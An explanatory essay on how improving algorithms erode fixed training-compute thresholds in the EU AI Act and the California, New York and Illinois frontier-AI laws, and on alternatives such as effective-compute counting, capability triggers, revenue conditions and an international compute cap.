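Forecasters who have read much the same evidence disagree by years. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic continues to compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz finds that such an extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. He projects that Claude will lead a majority of it by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. These extrapolations are based on about a year of unusual data.

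In Kwa's model from February 2026, a simplified version of an earlier forecast, AI does 99% of AI research in about 2032. Ho, writing in the same month, leaned towards thinking that automation would not lead to runaway progress, because compute would be a strong bottleneck. Ho still gave about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year, which would take five years at the current rate Ho estimated. If growth in compute drives algorithmic progress, as Ege Erdil argues, software progress would slow if compute growth slowed.

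Kwa's and Ho's forecasts came before METR's assessment, which should move them towards earlier dates. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's central estimate surprised even a researcher who follows the question closely. The assessment is much weaker evidence about whether compute will become a bottleneck later, which is where Ho's view differs most from Cotra's extrapolation. Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period, so nobody has yet observed fast AI-assisted research on a fixed stock of chips.

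### Could small training runs be enough?

The usual argument that a training method needing far less compute exists is based on the human brain. A child learns to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs, with a brain that uses about 20 watts. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate, twenty years of learning take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the compute used for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. Someone who found an equally efficient method could train a very capable system on a modest number of chips.

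One reply is that evolution shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to repeat that search or find a shortcut. The comparison with the brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not when people will work out how to do it. Ho accepts that one method, or many small ones together, could in principle bring very large gains at today's scale, but argues that researchers would probably have found such methods already if they were easy to find. The possibility is still hard to dismiss altogether, because a very large number of capable AI systems doing research might succeed where people have not.

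Past breakthroughs also give little reason to expect that an efficient method would make large training runs pointless. Developers responded to the Transformer by training much larger models, and KataGo's training compute grew 29-fold after its methods had cut the compute needed fiftyfold. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models began with little compute and then took a growing share. Developers with many chips would lose their advantage under a new method only if extra compute stopped improving its results, which has not happened so far with any major method in language models.

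## Compute thresholds in current law and how algorithmic progress weakens them

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which AI models and developers extra duties apply to, and each has written a fixed number of operations into law. Better algorithms and data keep improving the models that developers can build with that much compute, so the same threshold corresponds to different capabilities every year.

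### The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of the developer's revenue. The compute total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), developers must evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission, and protect the model against theft and misuse. These rules began to apply in August 2025, and companies had a year to comply.

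The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. Under *Article 52*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The criteria in the firm's copy of *Annex 13* include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data, as well as compute.

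The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the whole law. The AI Act Service Desk's text of Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so, but gives no formula or timetable. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July.

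### Three state laws at 10²⁶ FLOP

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations stops developers from avoiding the law by training with whole-number arithmetic. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

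Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short transparency report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly tell the state about risks from using its models internally. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a single incident, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

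The fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A company below it that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations still has reporting duties but does not face these fines for ignoring them.

New York's RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also treated a smaller model as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million distilling an existing one into it. An amendment then replaced the spending test with California's revenue condition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, the New York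 State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no distillation clause.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue figures as the other two states' laws. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls unique among the three.

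| Law | Threshold | Revenue condition | Main duties | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million for most duties | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | The state legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million for most duties | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration | The state legislature |
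| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million for most duties | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | The state legislature |

In each state, an agency will regularly advise lawmakers on updating the law. California's first recommendations are due by January 2027, New York's first report comes in 2028, and Illinois's is due by January 2029. New York's agency can also make rules to carry out the act, but the act does not expressly allow it to change the threshold.

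The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above that threshold until the Secretary of Commerce set a more detailed test. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) knew of no model above 10²⁶ at the end of 2024, and of about 20 above 10²⁵. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the 10²⁶ threshold may never have applied to any model while the order was in force.

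### Why lawmakers chose compute

SB 53 directs the agency that reviews its definitions to look for ones that let developers know before training begins whether the law will apply to them, are simple to apply, and allow outsiders to verify the result. Recital 112 of the AI Act similarly justifies using compute on the grounds that training takes a lot of planning, including reserving chips in advance, so developers can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold.

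Compute works very well as an early warning because developers have to plan large training runs in advance. At their rated speed, 10,000 A100 chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Tests for dangerous capabilities can't begin until there is a model to test, and their results can depend on how hard the testers try.

Compute also tracks training cost, so a compute threshold helps to spare small companies. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 includes the argument that the developers it covers are spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A rough calculation supports this. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and large runs use around 40% of that. At $3 per chip-hour, close to the rate for training nanochat, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $200 million and 10²⁵ costs about $20 million.

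The weak point of compute thresholds is outside verification, because compute is easy to check with access to the developer's records but much harder without it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, agrees that large training runs are easier to detect and count than data or algorithms, because they need physical chips and a great deal of power. But the EU, the 2023 US order and Britain's voluntary system all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and none had an independent technical way to check them.

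### How quickly capabilities fall below a fixed threshold

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The time until it takes only 10²⁵ is

years = 1 ÷ log₁₀(yearly fall in compute)

If the compute required falls threefold each year, it takes 1/log₁₀ 3 = 1/0.477, or about 2.1 years, to fall tenfold. The table applies this formula to the earlier estimates of software progress. The lowest rate excludes the part of the threefold fall that may come from training runs growing larger.

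| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10²³ |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 2.4 × 10²² |
| 60-fold | Under 7 months | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

If a model only just crosses the states' threshold, another developer could match it within weeks or months using less compute than the threshold. Regulators have more time with more powerful models. One outside guess is that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with about 10²⁷ FLOP. If that is right and the compute needed to match it falls threefold each year, an equivalent model would need less than 10²⁶ FLOP after 2.1 years and less than 10²⁵ after 4.2. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, it would take one year and two years.

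The higher rates, Scher's 16-fold and 60-fold a year, deserve more weight here than in a forecast of the best models because they measure catch-up progress, which lets developers match existing capabilities with less compute than a threshold specifies. A model is equally dangerous whether its developer caught up through a new algorithm or by training it on a larger model's answers. The 60-fold rate is still hard to believe over several years, because after three, a capability that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP would take a single A100 about 17 days. Catching up on published tests may also be easier than catching up on the capabilities regulators worry about, such as helping someone make a weapon.

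State procedures are slow by comparison. Illinois's agency doesn't have to recommend changes until two and a half years after the governor signed the law. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 16-fold if it fell threefold a year, and more than 300-fold if it fell tenfold a year. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendations.

California lawmakers considered a definition that would have adjusted automatically for algorithmic progress. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a predecessor of SB 53, would have covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, what 10²⁶ operations could produce in 2024. As algorithms improved, smaller training runs would have met that test. The final bill used fixed numbers instead, and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

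### More ordinary models above the threshold

Growing compute budgets cause the opposite problem, because a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers many others. Training compute for the leading language models grows about fivefold a year. As of April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months.

Even a developer with a fixed budget will eventually cross the EU's compute threshold. At the prices above, $10 million buys about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold. If chips deliver 49% more computation per dollar each year, the same $10 million will buy 10²⁵ FLOP in about 21 months. The company will then have the duties of a systemic-risk developer, although it is no bigger than before and has fallen further behind the leaders.

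France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Anyone worried that capable models will fall below the threshold would want a lower one. Both sides can cite rapid progress in AI because they disagree about the threshold's purpose.

The compute threshold should fall as algorithms improve if the danger depends on what a model can do. With threefold yearly software progress, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. A model may still be dangerous even if it looks ordinary next to the leading ones. But if the danger comes mainly from capabilities that nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, where new capabilities usually appear.

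California has largely chosen the second aim. Its agency must recommend definitions that keep the law on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the law's findings mention sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, so the agency would probably recommend a higher threshold as budgets grow. Article 51 of the AI Act is less clear. It allows the threshold to be changed to "reflect the state of the art", which could justify raising it because leading runs are larger or lowering it because each FLOP achieves more.

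### Wider access and a higher frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training: more developers can reach a given capability (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher capability with the resources it already has (the performance effect).

Suppose one developer can use up to 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and another can use up to 10²⁴. At first, only the larger developer can train a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP. If a new method cuts the compute needed tenfold, the smaller developer can train that model too, and the larger one can train a model that would previously have needed 10²⁷ FLOP, which was beyond both of them.

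A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP works well for the performance effect, because the larger developer is above it both before and after an algorithmic improvement, but it doesn't cover the access effect, because the smaller developer stays far below it. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the largest spenders to discover most new capabilities first, which gives them and governments some time to study a danger and prepare defences before it spreads. How much time depends on how quickly others catch up, and not every dangerous capability has a defence.

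The developers who gain access would mostly fall outside the American laws for two reasons, because their models would be trained with too little compute and their revenue would be too low. A model that costs $200 million to train today would cost about $2 million in three years if software efficiency improved threefold a year and chips kept improving at their recent pace. If software efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would cost about $60,000. A start-up or a university with far less than $500 million in revenue could pay that. If legislators lowered the compute threshold but kept the revenue condition, these developers would still be exempt from the most important duties and from the fines.

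Efficiency gains that grow with scale favour the developers who spend the most on compute. The table compares two hypothetical methods. One doubles efficiency at 10²³ FLOP, and its advantage grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in small experiments. The other increases efficiency tenfold at every scale.

| Training compute | Effective compute, same gain at every scale | Effective compute, scale-dependent gain |
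|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²³ |
| 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ | 6.6 × 10²⁸ |

The largest developer's lead over the smallest stays at 10,000-fold if the gain is the same at every scale, but grows to about 330,000-fold with the scale-dependent gain. The compute needed to match an old capability also falls more slowly, because each new method helps less in the smaller runs that now suffice to reach it. If most progress were scale-dependent in this way, a fixed threshold would keep covering the most important models for longer than expected from the headline rates.

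Other improvements have the opposite effect. Better training text may help small models more than large ones, and distillation mostly helps developers who are catching up. Nobody has measured the net effect of the two kinds of improvement at the compute levels the laws use as thresholds.

The access effect would matter even more for an international agreement that banned large training runs instead of requiring reports about them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties in verifying such a limit. Inspectors looking for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP can ignore many small data centres, but they would have to check those too if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough for the same capability.

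### What training compute leaves out

A developer can also improve a model's performance without a large new training run. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways to do this and estimate how much compute each one saves. The estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

The 2023 order didn't make clear whether compute used for fine-tuning counted toward its threshold, which left a possible loophole. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning improves a language model's general performance by about 2% once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. It can help much more on narrow tasks such as mathematics. The EU and all three states now count fine-tuning compute.

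The state definitions still seem to leave a gap when two companies each do part of a model's training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes it, and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, so on a plain reading neither company qualifies.

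Reusing an existing model can save more, because distillation and related methods can cut training compute by up to a factor of about ten. A developer with a suitable teacher model could stay just under 10²⁶ operations and match a model that would have taken nearly 10²⁷ to train from scratch. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which covers producing the teacher's answers but not necessarily training the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos find the Act unclear on whether that training counts when the teacher is itself below the threshold. New York's original distillation clause addressed the problem directly, at least for projects that cost $5 million or more.

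Developers can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it, instead of training the larger one from scratch. This reduces the compute needed by an estimated 20 to 76%. At the top of that range, a model that would have required 10²⁶ FLOP requires 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is below the states' threshold but still above the EU's.

The largest gap in these thresholds is that they leave out the compute used to run a finished model. A language model can answer better if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and programming, far more compute per answer can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

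Training a model with less compute and using more for each answer saves compute overall only if the model gives few enough answers. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. Using a thousand times as much takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 11 minutes on one A100 at its rated speed. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ saves nearly 10²⁶, enough for about 500 million such answers. A company with a popular chatbot could use up the saving within weeks, but someone who wants help planning one attack needs only a few answers and would keep almost all of it.

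Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the AI Act's threshold, the 2023 US order and Britain's emerging code all exclude inference compute, and the state definitions do too. They do count reinforcement learning, so the compute used to train reasoning models this way adds to the total, but the compute used to generate their long answers doesn't.

### Whether a first filter is enough

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that many of the techniques that improve models most are "currently completely ignored by compute thresholds" (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos). More compute also doesn't reliably produce a more capable model. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 but took less compute to train,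 so a threshold between the two would have covered only the weaker model.

Pistillo and Villalobos cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that a threshold also rewards companies for staying just below it without making their models any safer. This seems a minor risk for the leading companies at present, because compliance costs little compared with a $200 million training run, and a company would lose more by training a weaker model than it would save by avoiding the duties. Deliberately staying below the threshold is more plausible for a smaller developer whose next model would be its first above it.

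Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold is only a first filter, and that the precautions a model needs should then depend on tests of the model itself. The state laws partly follow this design. Training compute determines which developers must have a safety framework, and in it they must explain how they will recognise dangerous capabilities. Ansari's *Beyond Training* similarly treats thresholds as a useful first screen but not a complete system.

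This answers only half of Hooker's objection. If a threshold covers a harmless model, later testing can show that the model is harmless, and only some effort is wasted. But a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may never be tested. The filter defence therefore works best while nearly all dangerous models come from very large training runs. That is probably still true when a capability first appears, because the leading developers use their efficiency gains to build stronger models and stay far above the threshold. It becomes less true of each capability as other developers learn to reproduce it.

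The European Commission can designate models whatever their compute, which partly remedies the problem in the EU. But the Commission or the scientific panel first has to find out about the model, and they may not notice a small developer. The states have no equivalent power. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models but don't require it. SB 53's findings say that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that California may then need another law.

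## Proposals for rules that hold up as algorithms improve

Lawmakers can respond to better algorithms by moving the compute threshold, choosing a different trigger, or restricting the research that makes training cheaper. How well each option works depends on how quickly algorithms improve. The usual assumption is that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A useful comparison is a thirtyfold fall, which lies between the two highest estimates for developers who are catching up.

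### Lowering the threshold

Barnett argues that once developers can train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, regulators have to lower it. A law could set a timetable, such as a threefold cut every January, or let an agency choose the threshold. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update its threshold from January 2027, according to Pistillo and Villalobos.

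If algorithms improve threefold each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ within three years to keep covering the same capabilities. A run of that size costs about $8 million at $3 per chip-hour. If they improve thirtyfold each year, the threshold has to fall to 3.7 × 10²¹, or about $8,000 of compute, and a law meant for a few large companies would cover student projects.

A timetable also requires lawmakers to guess how fast the compute needed will fall. If the law cuts the threshold threefold a year while the compute needed falls thirtyfold, the threshold will be a thousand times too high after three years. Regular reviews can correct such errors, but to keep the threshold within a factor of ten of the compute needed, regulators would have to act every two years if that compute falls threefold a year and every eight months if it falls thirtyfold. A review can also raise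 the threshold. Ansari cites advice from Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically.

The main objection is the burden on smaller companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised it in October 2026 against a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, and Sacks warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Cheaper chips would have this effect even with a fixed threshold, and a falling threshold would bring it on sooner. Lawmakers could lighten the duties for smaller runs, so that an $8 million run required only a notice and a few tests. That might work at the lower rate of progress, but it wouldn't work for $8,000 runs, because no agency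 could track them all.

### Counting effective compute

Regulators could keep the threshold and change how they count compute towards it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose this for techniques that save training compute by building on an existing model. When a developer distils a larger model, regulators would assume a saving of up to tenfold, so a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could count as 2 × 10²⁶. They suggest a similar but smaller correction when a developer enlarges a trained model.

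These corrections leave out the ordinary improvement of training methods and data. To include it, regulators would multiply each run's compute by the gain since some reference year. After three years of progress at threefold a year, a run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as 10²⁶. At thirtyfold a year, a run of 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP would count as the same amount. The law would therefore cover the same small runs as a threshold perfectly adjusted for progress. Regulators would need a measurement of the pace rather than a forecast, but published estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and a developer near the threshold would cite the lowest.

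The result also depends on which older method regulators compare against. A mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might count as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the comparison is with a dense Transformer, and as 10²⁸ FLOP if it is with an LSTM.

The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 used 2024 as its reference year to avoid this problem. But no publicly known model had used more than 10²⁶ operations by the end of that year, so regulators would have had to estimate the test scores of a model that might not exist.

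They could instead name a real model and its published scores. A developer could use smaller runs to estimate whether a planned run would beat those scores. This is more workable, but it is a capability test that uses compute only to predict the result.

### Triggers based on tested capability

In the veto message that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks". A capability trigger ties regulation to the risks. For example, duties might begin when a model can find and exploit flaws in well-defended software. Better algorithms don't weaken such a rule, because it covers any model that can do this, whether it took 10²⁶ or 10²² FLOP to train. But regulators have to decide whose models to test, which gets harder the faster algorithms improve. They can probably find most of the developers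 who could afford to train a dangerous model if training costs $8 million, but not if it costs $8,000.

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes that qualified outside testers examine every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Large models found to be harmless could still be released. But dangerous models below the threshold would go untested, so the threshold would still need to fall as algorithms improve.

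Amodei's later outline relies less on the size of the training run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. Evaluators with the same access as employees could notice a dangerous capability during development, whatever the FLOP count. The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Whether the wait applies depends on what the model can do and how the company uses it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

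Any capability trigger is limited because a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it. Barnett points out that the weights of the leading open models (the numbers that training produces) take up only about a terabyte, and that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Test scores are also hard to translate into a level of risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

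A partial answer is to test unfinished versions of the model during training. Inspectors could then pause the run if they saw something worrying. They would need to know about the run before it starts, and planned compute is still the most practical basis for requiring notice.

### Rules for large developers

A rule can also apply to companies based on their size. Most duties in the American state laws do this through a $500 million revenue condition. Sacks seems to favour something similar, since he has said that some ideas in the Anthropic bill could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies". Better algorithms don't reduce a company's revenue, so the largest developers remain covered at either rate of progress.

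A dollar limit on each training run is less durable. The final version of SB 1047 covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A run of that size now costs about $200 million. If chips keep delivering 49% more computation per dollar each year, the same run will cost less than $100 million in under two years, and the bill would no longer have covered the resulting model.

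Regulators could also look at how much of its compute a company uses for research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that each company record the GPU-hours and purpose of every computing job in a database and publish a summary. To slow progress, companies would use a smaller share of their compute to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

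Cotra's formula, in which the pace of software progress rises with the square root of the compute for experiments, gives a rough estimate of the effect. If compute for experiments were cut by the same proportion as compute for capabilities research as a whole, software progress would slow to 55% of its former pace on a logarithmic scale. Threefold yearly progress would become 1.8-fold, and thirtyfold would become 6.5-fold. Like Amodei's speed limit, this would slow software progress itself. But the effect wouldn't last if companies kept buying chips. A company that tripled its compute every year would have as much for capabilities research after 13 months as it had before the cut.

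Companies would also have a reason to mislabel capabilities research. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that further audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

No rule of this kind reaches small developers. With cheaper chips and thirtyfold software progress a year, a model that costs $200 million to train today would cost about $2,200 in three years, compared with about $2 million at threefold progress. Liability law covers some of this gap because it applies to companies of any size that cause harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that new legislation should not weaken liability law, and that complying with the legislation should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its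 own. A small company could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the developers that the other rules miss.

### An international cap on training and research

Some researchers want to prohibit large training runs everywhere. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute, and an international agency to enforce it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a much more detailed draft agreement. They want to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country.

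The draft has three compute limits:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models older than the agreement | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American states'. Scher and colleagues call it a guess, chosen to leave room for algorithmic progress. They limit further training separately because between 50 and 100 existing models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Many of these models are public, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable, but large modifications would still take a lot of compute.

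Before a run in the monitored range, the developer would submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method in the code would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Existing AI models could keep running there. Inspectors could limit the data connections between groups of chips, because training needs far more traffic between chips than answering users' questions does.

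The agreement would also restrict research, because Scher and colleagues expect a cap on compute alone to fail. If algorithms needed a third as much compute each year for the same result, governments would have to lower the size at which they monitor clusters by two-thirds each year to get the same protection, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, or about two years' progress at once. A different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

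The proposal would restrict research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. An international technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

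To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They also point to American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret by default, even when private citizens discover it.

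The limits could be changed much faster than those in current laws. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. Even if algorithmic efficiency improved thirtyfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall only about 1.3-fold in 30 days, so this procedure could keep up with it.

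### When a large run fits on a small cluster

*The Closing Window*, which Barnett published in August 2026, centrally argues that lowering a threshold quickly doesn't help once people can train dangerous models on chips that nobody monitors. A compute cap works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and the models that people can train below the cap are safe. When algorithmic progress makes models below the cap dangerous, governments can lower the cap, but this works only while advanced models still need monitored clusters.

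The limit of 16 H100s makes it possible to estimate when this would happen. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, using low-precision arithmetic at half the chips' rated speed. In a year it could perform about 5 × 10²³. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today is therefore out of reach by a factor of 200, and the time until a year-long run on the cluster is enough is

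years = log 200 ÷ log(yearly fall in compute)

For a threefold fall, this gives 2.30 ÷ 0.477, or 4.8 years. The table also shows the result for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column shows how soon the monitoring limit would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one to give the same protection as today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10²⁶ FLOP run fits on 16 H100s | 10²⁷ FLOP run fits on 16 H100s | Limit must fall to one H100 |
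|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 9.0 years | 12.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 3-fold | 4.8 years | 6.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 30-fold | 1.6 years | 2.2 years | 10 months |

The pace of algorithmic progress affects the time more than the size of the run does. Going from threefold to thirtyfold progress a year cuts the time by about two-thirds, while making the run ten times as large adds about two years at the lower rate and eight months at the higher one. Faster chips would not change these times, because the draft defines the limit by computing power, not the number of chips.

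The higher rates may not last for several years, and scale-dependent methods help less in small runs, so the table includes a rate of 1.8-fold. But people could distil capable models that are already public, or combine several small clusters over the internet. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled opponent might evade the providers.

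Monitoring technology may arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The total of 5.5 to 8 years is longer than the 4.8 years in the threefold row. Until then, governments would have to rely on inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often replace the missing technology.

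By the same formula, the research ban would have to limit efficiency gains to at most about 30% a year to keep a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today off small clusters for twenty years. On a logarithmic scale, the ban would have to remove about three-quarters of the progress if efficiency would otherwise improve threefold a year, or 92% if it would otherwise improve thirtyfold.

Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that governments could abuse them. They reply that uncontrolled development carries a greater danger of tyranny, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence might hold unrivalled power. Amodei rejects a halt, arguing that it is infeasible and would give up great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues' draft addresses the last point by including China and verifying its compliance,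 but they admit that neither government is currently willing to sign.

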